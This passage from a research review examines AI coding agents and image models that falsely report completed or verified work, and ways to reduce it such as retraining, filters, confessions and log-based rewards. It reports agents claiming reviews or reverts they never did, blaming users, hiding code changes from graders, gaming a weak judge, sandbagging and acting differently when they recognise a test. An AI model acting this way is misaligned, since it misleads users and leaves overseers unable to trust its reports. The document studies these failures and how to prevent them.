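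The episodes seem sound. Two experts accepted 93% of a sample of 200, and GPT-5.4's labels for the type of breakdown matched the experts' in 84% of a sample of 100. It is less clear how many of the 3,640 are fabricated references. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including "executable verification", and that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

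The agent's reply contained a fabricated reference if it never ran the verification, but it may instead have run the checks it described, which didn't involve the missing column, and drawn too strong a conclusion from them. Tang and colleagues marked the cause of this episode as impossible to determine, as they did for about half of the misreporting episodes. The logs often lack the necessary detail. More than a third of the candidates that the second pass rejected were claims that an agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the recorded chat.

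Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per message fell. This doesn't show that agents misreported more often, because the share would also grow if coding mistakes became rarer and false reports stayed as common as before. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions alone, so part of it may come from the rising number of command-line sessions, where misreporting has always made up a larger share of episodes.

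### Public bug reports

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is a study of 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports and requests from users) in the repositories of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The table shows the types of failure closest to fabricated references. One incident can belong to more than one type.

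| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims an action or investigation with no evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forges evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presents a flawed or unchecked solution as safe | 50 | 9.1% |

Al Hasan and Biswas call the first type "deception", but say the word describes the output, not the model's intent. The first two types usually fit the definition of a fabricated reference. The third often doesn't, since an agent can call bad code "production-ready" without claiming to have tested it.

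These shares are weak evidence of how often agents make such claims. People seldom file a public report about a small annoyance, and the reviewers rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity. Nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. The counts are also inexact. When Al Hasan and Biswas separately coded what the agent did in each incident, they counted 60 cases of fabrication during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the table for all tasks.

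In one of the better-documented cases, from 30 September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code without changing any existing code. According to the developer's report, the agent changed a configuration file anyway and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to code, showed no changes, but the changes were still there. A separate mistake by the agent then crashed the service, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback.

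If the report is accurate, the claimed reversal is a fabricated reference. The claim about `git diff` is harder to judge. The basic command doesn't list changes that have been committed (saved to the project's history). The developer also complained that the agent had pushed code to the shared repository without asking, and code has to be committed before it can be pushed. The agent may therefore have run the command, correctly seen no changes listed, and misunderstood the result. Only the full transcript could settle this. The report also refers to its own author as "User", so an AI model may have helped write it.

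In another report, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. It later wrote that it had "tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it". This statement is weak evidence of a motive because the agent wrote it after the user had confronted it, when it was likely to produce such an apology whether or not the apology described what had happened.

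### What developers publish about newer models

Developers describe a new model's tests and known faults in a document called a system card. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models now score "false completion claims". These cards include the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Both companies therefore still treat false reports of success as a problem, including in models released after OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure.

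Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the June card, gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests a large improvement on one kind of task, though the figures appear to come from a test rather than from systems in use.

The same card also describes failures in real work at Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic identified six recurring patterns of failure from 886 sessions of internal use. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The 886 sessions can't be used to calculate a rate of false claims, because only some such guesses are fabricated references and the patterns also include bypassing safety restrictions.

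Some published findings are easy to misapply. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a monitoring rate of under 0.01% of completions, but this counts cases of disabled permission checks, not false reports. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, but this refers to a model asserting things it knows to be false because its instructions ask it to. An agent that claims an unfinished review is complete usually has no such instruction.

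Anthropic's current model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the model's system card, which has separate sections on impossible tasks, pilot use and honesty. Anthropic's advice to developers may also reflect what happens in practice. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers what to do when "a turn ends before the work is done", and how to prompt for progress updates and final reports. Stopping early can lead to a false claim, though it isn't one itself, because the agent then has to report on work it hasn't finished.

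### Why the rates in tests are higher

The rates seen in use look much lower than most of those from tests. The table compares three rates from use with the rate of explicit overclaims in OverclaimBench, calculated here as a share of all runs.

| Source | Rate | Out of | How a false claim comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 thinking | 2.1% | Responses in representative conversations | The chain of thought shows signs of deception |
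| Tang and colleagues | At most 17.7% | Recorded coding sessions | The developer objects in the chat |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 15.7% | Confirmed public reports of failures | A user files a report |
| Smyth and colleagues | 35.9% | Runs of long file reviews | Software and an AI judge compare the claim with the log |

Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Most real requests give a model little opportunity to misreport its work. A question about grammar, for example, involves no files or tools. OverclaimBench consists entirely of long reviews with scattered evidence. In Huyut's short banking conversations, agents claimed actions they hadn't taken only 0.1% of the time.

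A mixture of the two kinds of task can produce a low overall rate even if agents behave exactly as they do in tests. Suppose 5% of real requests are long reviews, with false claims in 36% of them, and the rest are short tasks with false claims in 0.1%. The overall rate is

0.05 × 36% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 1.9%

The 5% is invented, so its closeness to OpenAI's 2.1% is not evidence of anything. But someone who uses agents mainly for long reviews would see a rate near 36%, and the average would be of little use to them.

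Task choice matters just as much when comparing different tests. Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time according to Anthropic's figures, but it explicitly overclaimed in 39 of its 100 runs in Smyth and colleagues' test. A low rate of dishonest reporting on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

The rates measured in use are also too low, probably by a lot, because they count only the false claims that someone detects. Tang and colleagues' method would have missed Fable 5's false claim to have read a billing service's full source code, because nothing crashed that would have made a developer object. The developer discovered the false report about the database feature only by trying the feature straight away. Complaints therefore mostly reveal false claims that quickly cause visible problems, while the more dangerous ones may go unnoticed for months.

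OpenAI measured deception in both tests and real conversations, using the same definition. In tests with missing images, broken browsers and impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 thinking had deception rates of 9% to 17%, several times its rate in real conversations. The tests also exaggerate its improvement on o3, whose deception rate was about 3 to 10 times as high in the tests but only 2.3 times as high in real conversations. This difference would be expected if OpenAI's training helped most in the situations the model had practised, although the increase in missing citations also reduced the overall improvement.

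A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, real users would see false claims more often than testers do on the same tasks.

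Researchers could settle much of this by applying OverclaimBench's method to real work. They would draw a random sample of sessions with complete logs, list the claims about completed actions in each final report, and check every claim against the log, whether or not the user complained. Some of the data they need already exists, since part of Tang and colleagues' collection comes from a tool that records command-line sessions with their tool calls. The audit would give the rate of false claims per report and per type of task, and the fraction of false claims that users notice.

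## Training models to admit missing input, and filters that check for it

Status lines and evidence contracts reduce fabricated references by changing the prompt. Developers can also retrain a model to admit when input is missing, or add a separate program that checks the input and withholds an answer when it can't support one.

### Rewarding models for admitting failure

For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks around problems it had seen in earlier reasoning models. Some coding tasks were impossible because the agent lacked network access or the necessary hardware, or because the job was far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool, such as the web browser, or made it return error codes. OpenAI also deleted essential parts of users' requests, such as the image that a question was about. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete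 the task.

OpenAI then measured deception on similar tasks, including a set of chart questions with every chart removed. The table compares the results with those for o3 and adds two later models from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). All the GPT models are the reasoning versions.

| Deception rate | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
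| Browsing with a broken browser | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 improved on o3 by a wide margin in all three tests, and for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that have false premises, lack necessary details or can't be answered for some other reason. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

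The improvement on missing charts didn't last, even though OpenAI describes its safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before. Some of the rise from 9% to 34% may come from a change in scoring, since the GPT-5 card counts responses classified as deceptive and the later card counts attempts to answer. But GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 under the same scoring.

OpenAI attributes part of that drop to GPT-5.2 prioritizing strict format instructions, such as "Only output an integer", over declining to answer. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 89% of the time under strict formats and 54% under lenient ones, while GPT-5.1 did so 34% of the time under both. This can't account for the rise from 34% to 54% under lenient formats, which OpenAI doesn't explain.

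The increase on coding tasks is less worrying. In some of those tasks, the request doesn't match the code the agent has been given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt instead of just claiming success.

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate in real conversations fell by almost four fifths while the missing-chart rate rose. Few real conversations involve a missing chart, so the average over all of them can improve while that case gets worse. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations typical of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated deception from the results. This method is sensible for predicting the overall rate, but it could easily miss a failure like GPT-5.2's.

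Admitting that something is missing is also different from asking for it. On a set of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists poorer questioning "when information may be missing" among the newer model's main weaknesses.

### Unfinished work that nothing prevented

Models that OpenAI released later still misreport their work on other kinds of task. In the main file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete and misled the user in 205 of them (93.6%). They explicitly claimed a full review in 106 and did not mention the gap in the other 99. The three Claude models misled the user in 138 of 189 incomplete reviews (73.0%).

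This doesn't contradict GPT-5's scores, because the tests measure different things. In OpenAI's tests, something outside the agent blocks the task, and an honest agent reports that it couldn't do it. Smyth and colleagues' agents had working tools and access to every file but stopped reading early, so an honest report would have said that they hadn't read everything. A model can learn to report an error message without learning to keep track of which files it skipped. Smyth and colleagues also count failing to mention a gap as misleading, so their standard is stricter than a test for false claims alone.

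We also can't tell whether OpenAI's training helped with the file reviews. Testing that would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a version that didn't get the training, which nobody outside OpenAI has.

The broken file reader in Guo and colleagues' tests is closer to what OpenAI trained on, but GPT-5 still did not report most of the reader's failures. Many of those tests required a fixed answer format, which may have created the same conflict between following the format and being honest that OpenAI later saw in GPT-5.2.

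Anthropic tests two kinds of missing input separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 500 prompts require tools the model doesn't have, and another 500 refer to missing attachments or other absent content. Scoring the two sets separately could show whether training a model to admit that a tool is missing also helps it admit that a file is missing.

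### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues published a more detailed experiment in October 2026, using open models that take images and text. They had argued that ordinary training barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image and never shows it an invalid one. Their method, TIDE, has one training stage for each problem.

In the contrast stage, the model receives a question and five candidate images, one of which is correct. It computes a list of numbers for the question and another for each image, and the cosine similarity *s* measures how well the two lists match, on a scale from −1 to 1. The loss is

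L = −log [ exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2) ]

where s₀ is the score of the correct image and the sum covers all five. If every image scores the same, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, it falls to 0.43. This stage changes only the projector, the layer that passes information from the vision encoder to the language model, and doesn't use the answers to the questions.

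The second stage keeps the projector fixed and trains a small set of weights added to the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times:

| Image shown with the question | Response the model learns to give |
| --- | --- |
| The correct image | The ordinary answer |
| An all-black image | It can't answer because the image is blank |
| A wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray | It can't answer because the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
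| A wrong image from another domain, such as a scanned form | The same as for the other wrong image |

If *a* is the answer, *v* the correct image and *d*ᵤ the refusal for an invalid image *u*, the loss for one question is

L = −¼ [ log p(a | q, v) + Σᵤ log p(dᵤ | q, u) ]

so the three refusals together count three times as much as the answer.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions with the same four kinds of image. None of these questions or images had appeared in training. GPT-5.5 judged each response using a caption that described the image the model had received. A response to an invalid image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what a wrong image actually showed.

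They ran this on ten models and trained three of them more than once with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in total. The mirage rate fell in every configuration, from a range of 45.0% to 88.2% before training to a range of 2.9% to 18.1% after. The true rates are probably lower both before and after, because people who labelled a sample of responses agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts.

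### Where errors remain, and what they cost

The overall rates hide large differences between the kinds of invalid image. These are the averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, other domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
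| Correct image | Declined (false abstention) | 2.6% | 14.8% |

About 69% of the overall improvement comes from black images, and only 12% from wrong images from the same domain. A model can recognize a black image, or a form in place of an X-ray, without understanding the question in detail. To reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to check whether the image shows what the question is about. Among the ten domains, the remaining errors were most common in the two made up of chest X-rays.

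So the method helps least with what may be the most dangerous mistake in a hospital, a scan from the wrong patient. Better training on images may not be able to fix this, because "Is there a fracture?" makes sense for anyone's X-ray and the image often contains nothing that identifies the patient. Software that compares patient ID numbers would be more reliable.

The improvement comes with false abstention, in which the model declines to answer about a valid image. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in random seed, the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and it was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. The 2.9% at the bottom of the headline range comes from a second run of another model, InternVL3-8B. That run was hardly a success, because it declined 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

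Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common invalid images are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests have an invalid image, split equally among the three kinds. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 36 mirages and cause about 1,200 extra refusals of valid images, or about 34 refusals for each mirage prevented. That might be acceptable if a person reviews each refused case and a mirage could lead to surgery, but most people would stop using a shopping app that refused so many valid images.

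A developer can make a trained model decline less often by lowering the probability of the first word of a refusal. In one run this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When Ahmed and colleagues adjusted two runs to the same rate of false abstention, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 before. The random seed therefore seems to affect mostly how readily a model declines, and much less how well it tells valid images from invalid ones.

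### Which training examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training examples to find out which ones mattered. The table gives mirage rates on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Valid images declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
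| Valid only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and black | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Generic refusals | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

A model trained on black images learned to reject black images and almost nothing else. Training on wrong images from the same domain transferred well to wrong images from other domains, which are easier to spot, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

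For the generic refusals, Ahmed and colleagues paired valid images with text questions that had no answer, and kept the same wording for the refusal. The overall mirage rate was 77.3%, compared with 44.7% for the original model. They conclude that this kind of training doesn't drive the effect, which seems right. But any training on short answers to valid images raises the rate, to 96.4% in the second row, and the generic refusals removed some of that increase. Training on LRV-Instruction, an existing collection of examples that includes questions about objects absent from the image, gave a similar rate of 73.9%.

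Using two random training images as the wrong images for each question worked as well as choosing them carefully, with overall rates of 5.8% and 6.1% respectively. A developer could therefore build such examples simply by shuffling the images in an existing dataset.

The contrast stage also seems to matter little, although the method's theory is based on it. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, if images carry any information about the answers, a model that ignores them can't minimize the ordinary loss plus a contrast term. But the proof only covers a contrast between answer probabilities, and training with that version left the mirage rate near its original level. They used a cosine version instead, which on its own raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. On that model, using it before the second stage gave about the same result as the second stage alone. They didn't test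 the second stage alone on the other models, so the contrast stage may help some of them.

The benefits extended to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten domains out of training and tested on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training included all ten. On MMStar, a separate collection of image questions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy.

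The training also worked when the prompt demanded a direct answer, which doubled the original model's mirage rate but raised the retrained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. GPT-5.2 reacted very differently to strict formats. One possible reason is that TIDE teaches the retrained model to refuse in a full sentence when a question normally takes a one-word answer, so it learns to put honesty ahead of format. If so, OpenAI could add strict formats to its own tasks with missing images.

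All four kinds of example contain an image, even if it is black. The experiments therefore don't show how a retrained model responds when the upload fails and no image arrives, which is the case Asadi and colleagues tested. Training on black images didn't improve responses to wrong images, so it may not help with missing ones either.

### Filters that check the image

A filter decides whether a model's answer should reach the user, without changing the model. The simplest filters need no AI. The software that sends a request to a model can count the attachments and stop if there are none, or check whether an image's pixels vary. The pixel check would catch an all-black image nearly every time and would seldom reject a real photograph. For this case, it is cheaper than retraining and avoids almost all of the false abstentions that retraining causes.

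Wrong images need a filter that compares the picture with the question. Miah and colleagues use CLIP, a public model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP processes an image in small patches through many layers. At each layer, the filter finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their scores. If the image is relevant, this average should climb in the later layers. The filter combines four measures into one score:

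score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late average + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final match compares the whole image with the question. The late average covers the second half of the layers, the gain is the difference between that average and the first half's, and the slope measures the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

This score alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. A larger version also checks the pixels, estimates whether the image is medical, and asks the model whether the image fits the question. It reduced the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2% across 14 models. These rates are again shares of all inputs. Of the invalid images alone, the simple score let through 10% and the larger version 8% to 10%.

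How often the filter rejects valid images is less clear from the published figures. The simple score sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly into relevant, unrelated and blank. Another 7.5% were mirages, and the remaining 9.0% were other errors. If those other errors were all rejections of valid images, the filter rejected 36% of valid images. The real figure is lower if some of them only confused blank images with unrelated ones, which does no harm.

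The larger filter adds about 0.17 seconds to a response that takes 2.7 seconds. It uses the model's own assessment, so it can run only after the model has replied. The simple score can run before the model replies, which avoids generating an answer that would be discarded.

Ahmed and colleagues compared one of their retrained models against filters applied to the original model. One filter used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and another used the original model's internal activity.

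| Method (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Mirages on invalid images | Valid images declined | Valid images answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained with TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP filter | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Internal-activity filter | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

The filters prevent about as many mirages, but they leave fewer correct answers. The original model answered 55.2% of the valid questions correctly, and a filter can't raise that number because it can only discard answers. Each valid image it rejects by mistake may remove a correct one. The SigLIP filter rejected 25.8% of valid images. Rejecting that many at random would have left about 41% of the valid questions answered correctly, slightly more than the filter did. The internal-activity filter did better than random, probably because it tended to reject images that the model would have misread anyway.

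Retraining can also change the model's answers. Part of TIDE's advantage in accuracy comes from its second stage, which trains the model on correct answers to similar questions, rather than from better refusals. In the experiment with valid images only, that training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%. A fairer comparison would put the filter in front of a model trained on the same correct answers.

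A filter's results also depend on the model behind it. The mirage rate after filtering is the share of invalid images that pass the filter, multiplied by the share of those that the model answers as if they were valid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest original mirage rate of the ten models, which makes the filter look better. Ahmed and colleagues could compare the SigLIP filter with TIDE at the same rate of false abstention in 13 configurations. TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in nine of them, and the filter had clearly fewer in one.

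Prompting made the original model decline more valid images. Telling it to decline when the image didn't support an answer left a mirage rate of 7.0%, but it also declined 38.0% of valid images. Making it judge the image before answering cut the mirage rate to 0.8%, but it declined 71.4% of valid images.

### Confessions

Image filters can't catch an agent that claims to have read files it never opened. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to train models to report such false claims themselves, tested on a version of GPT-5. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. In a file review, an agent might claim in its answer to have read every file, then confess that it opened only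 41 of 100.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated without being detected therefore keeps its reward for the answer and receives another for admitting that it cheated.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honest confessions. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. Suppose also that a false confession fools its judge half the time. An honest confession can point to the exact line of code that contains the trick, so the judge will probably accept it more often than a false one, and it will earn more reward.

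OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right, and the judge increasingly missed the errors. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That makes the figure a share of all responses, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

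In follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues, the model's confessions were mostly right even before training if it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse on one in which models deliberately underperform. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

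Confessions seem better suited to overclaims than to mirages. OpenAI found that confessions mostly fail when the model is confused or hasn't noticed its mistake. An agent that skipped 59 files can check the record of its tool calls in context, but a model that processed a question as though a photograph were there may repeat the error in its confession. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer questions honestly but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

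Confessions are also hard to grade because the reward model has no access to the truth. It can check an admission against the evidence the model points to, but a confession that reports no problem is about as hard to check as the original answer. OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The user still receives the false claim unless someone reads the confession or software acts on it.

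Ideally, the ordinary report would include the admission. Anthropic (2026) tested something close to this with records of training sessions in which Claude models had hidden code changes from the automatic grader. It gave models these records and asked them to summarize the work. The request didn't mention the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them in 96.2% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, and the other Claude models in the comparison had lower ones. The rate could be lower in real sessions, because a model summarizing a record may well be more forthcoming than one that has just finished a task and will be graded on it.

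### Rewards that depend on the log

A false report is much less likely to earn a reward that depends on a record of what the agent did. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) applies this to an agent that writes weather reports. The agent has 12 turns in which it can run code or submit a report, followed by a compulsory final turn. The server that runs the code keeps its own record of whether the agent has gathered the required evidence, and the agent cannot change that record directly through its code or printed output.

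If the agent submits a report too early, the server rejects it, counts the attempt as a turn and lists the missing evidence. If the evidence is still missing at the end, the agent receives a fixed reward of −0.05, however good the report looks. A judge may still score the text for the researchers' information, but that score doesn't affect training.

This check confirms that the agent obtained the evidence, but not that each sentence of the report agrees with it. It also doesn't reward honesty, because an agent that writes "I could not retrieve the wind data" on its last turn gets the same −0.05 as one that invents the wind speed. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 does reward that kind of admission. A combined method could give a small positive reward for an admission that matches the server's record.

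*SeekJudge* (2026) produces rewards for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its instructions tell an AI judge to divide the goal into parts and check in the recorded steps whether the agent completed each one, because an agent's statement that the work is done is not proof. The judge labels a step as a false claim if the agent declared an unfinished task complete. It does not use this label if an earlier wrong action affected later steps, so an agent that booked the wrong flight and then reported success would be marked only for the wrong booking. This rule makes sense for finding where a task went wrong, but it would undercount false reports. The method also relies on an AI judge to decide whether the work is complete, and the judges in Advani's study did this poorly.

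Neither method compares each claim in the final report with the log. Smyth and colleagues do this for claims about reading files, but as a test rather than a reward. Their rule counts a file as touched once a single distinctive line from it has appeared. If the rule were used as a reward, an agent could learn to print one line from each of 100 files and pass the check after reviewing almost nothing.

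## What a model should say when something is missing

Retrained models and filters can decline to answer when input is missing, but a bare refusal doesn't tell the user what went wrong. A more useful reply includes a flag, which is a short statement of what evidence is missing and what the model can't conclude without it.

### The parts of a flag

The five elements by which Zhu and colleagues describe a failed task also make a good checklist for the reply:

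- what the user asked for
- what the model actually received
- what it can't conclude without the rest
- what it can still do
- what the user could supply

If an attachment is missing, for example, their rules let a model say so, ask for the file again, or give advice that doesn't depend on its contents, but they don't let it summarize the file. The table applies the checklist to four invented cases. A short flag can leave out any part that is obvious from the conversation.

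| Situation | Fabricated reference | Better reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chest X-ray with no earlier scan | "Heart size is unchanged." | "Comparison: no earlier X-ray supplied. The heart is normal in size, but I can't tell whether it has changed. If the archive holds an earlier X-ray, add it and I can compare them." |
| A lease that failed to load | "Your lease requires two months' notice." | "I can't find your notice period because no lease reached me. Please attach it again or paste the part about ending the tenancy. I can draft the letter now and leave the date blank." |
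| A patient record with an empty allergy field | "The record shows no known allergies." | "I looked up the patient's allergies and the field came back empty. That doesn't mean there are none. Please check the full chart or ask the patient before prescribing." |
| A repository of 90 files, 43 of them read | "I reviewed the whole repository and found two bugs." | "You asked for a full review. I have read 43 of the 90 files and found two bugs. I haven't opened the other 47, including the database code, so there may be more. I can read those next." |

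A model can also make an unsupported claim when it reports that something is missing. If it received one X-ray, it has no basis for writing "this is the patient's first X-ray," because the patient may have had others. It can write "no earlier X-ray supplied," which describes only the input. Similarly, it can report that it received no lease, but not that the upload failed or that the user forgot to attach the file.

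Zhu and colleagues told their scorers to watch for hedged guesses, such as "the notice period is probably two months", and for old data presented as current. A model given last month's prices should therefore say what date they are from.

Many gaps need no warning because the model can claim less. "The heart is normal in size," for example, relies only on the X-ray in front of the model. An agent that opened one file to answer a question about one function doesn't have to list the files it didn't open. The model needs to flag a gap when the user would otherwise assume it had seen more than it did. The flag should be next to the conclusion it limits, because a reader who sees "no serious problems found" at the top of a brief may never reach a note about 47 unread files at the bottom.

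### When to ask and when to go on

An agent that notices a gap should first try to fill it. Reading the other 47 files is usually better than reporting that they are unread, and asking a user for something the agent could look up wastes the user's time. If the agent can't fill the gap, what it does next should depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily the user could supply the answer.

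Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, turn this into a formula. Their agent can ask the user, search for information, take an action it can undo or take one it can't. The value of a move *a* is

Q(a) = p_success − λc − ηp_critical

where p_success is the probability that the task succeeds in the end, c is the expected cost of the interaction, and p_critical is the probability of an irreversible action without the required authorization. The weights λ and η set how much the last two matter.

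Suppose a user has two hotel bookings and tells an agent to cancel "the hotel". In another task, the agent is drafting a letter and doesn't know which date format the user prefers. The table uses invented probabilities, with λ = 0.2 and η = 1.

| Task | Move | p_success | c | p_critical | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel a booking | Guess | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Cancel a booking | Ask | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
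| Draft a letter | Guess | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Draft a letter | Ask | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.87 |

The agent should ask about the booking and go ahead with the letter. But the formula covers only what the agent does, so a guess about the date format scores the same whether or not the agent mentions it. A short note such as "I've put the day first" lets the user correct the format.

Partial help makes sense when some of the work doesn't depend on the missing item. If one of three contracts failed to load, the model can summarize the other two and identify the missing one, but it can't determine which of the three is cheapest.

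An agent should stop if the remaining work depends on the missing evidence, a wrong guess could do serious harm, and nobody is available to answer questions. For example, an agent working overnight that can't confirm whether a database has a backup should not delete the database. It can leave a note explaining what it needs.

It is less clear how well agents can learn to make these choices. Liu, Jiao and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks, tried every permitted kind of move at each one, and let the agent finish the task from there. They trained a small controller on the 3,115 outcomes and tested different rules for when it should step in. The results depended heavily on how often the controller overrode the agent. Under the best rule, the controller handed control back after proposing the same kind of move three times in a row, and the overall score rose by up to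 0.0575 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Asking one question didn't seem to offer much protection either. Between 3.4% and 4.8% of runs ended in a critical error, whichever kind of move came first. These rates aren't directly comparable, because many decision points offered no irreversible action. But the agent went back to its usual behaviour after the first move, and a question can't prevent a later mistake if the agent then acts without permission.

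Developers can also make a model's questions less disruptive. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. This is close to what the formula recommends, though the page gives no figures for how often Astra chooses correctly between asking and assuming.

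### What developers and radiologists expect

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published a new version, built around five values, on 29 October 2026. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" extends this value beyond claims about the world to an agent's claims about its own work.

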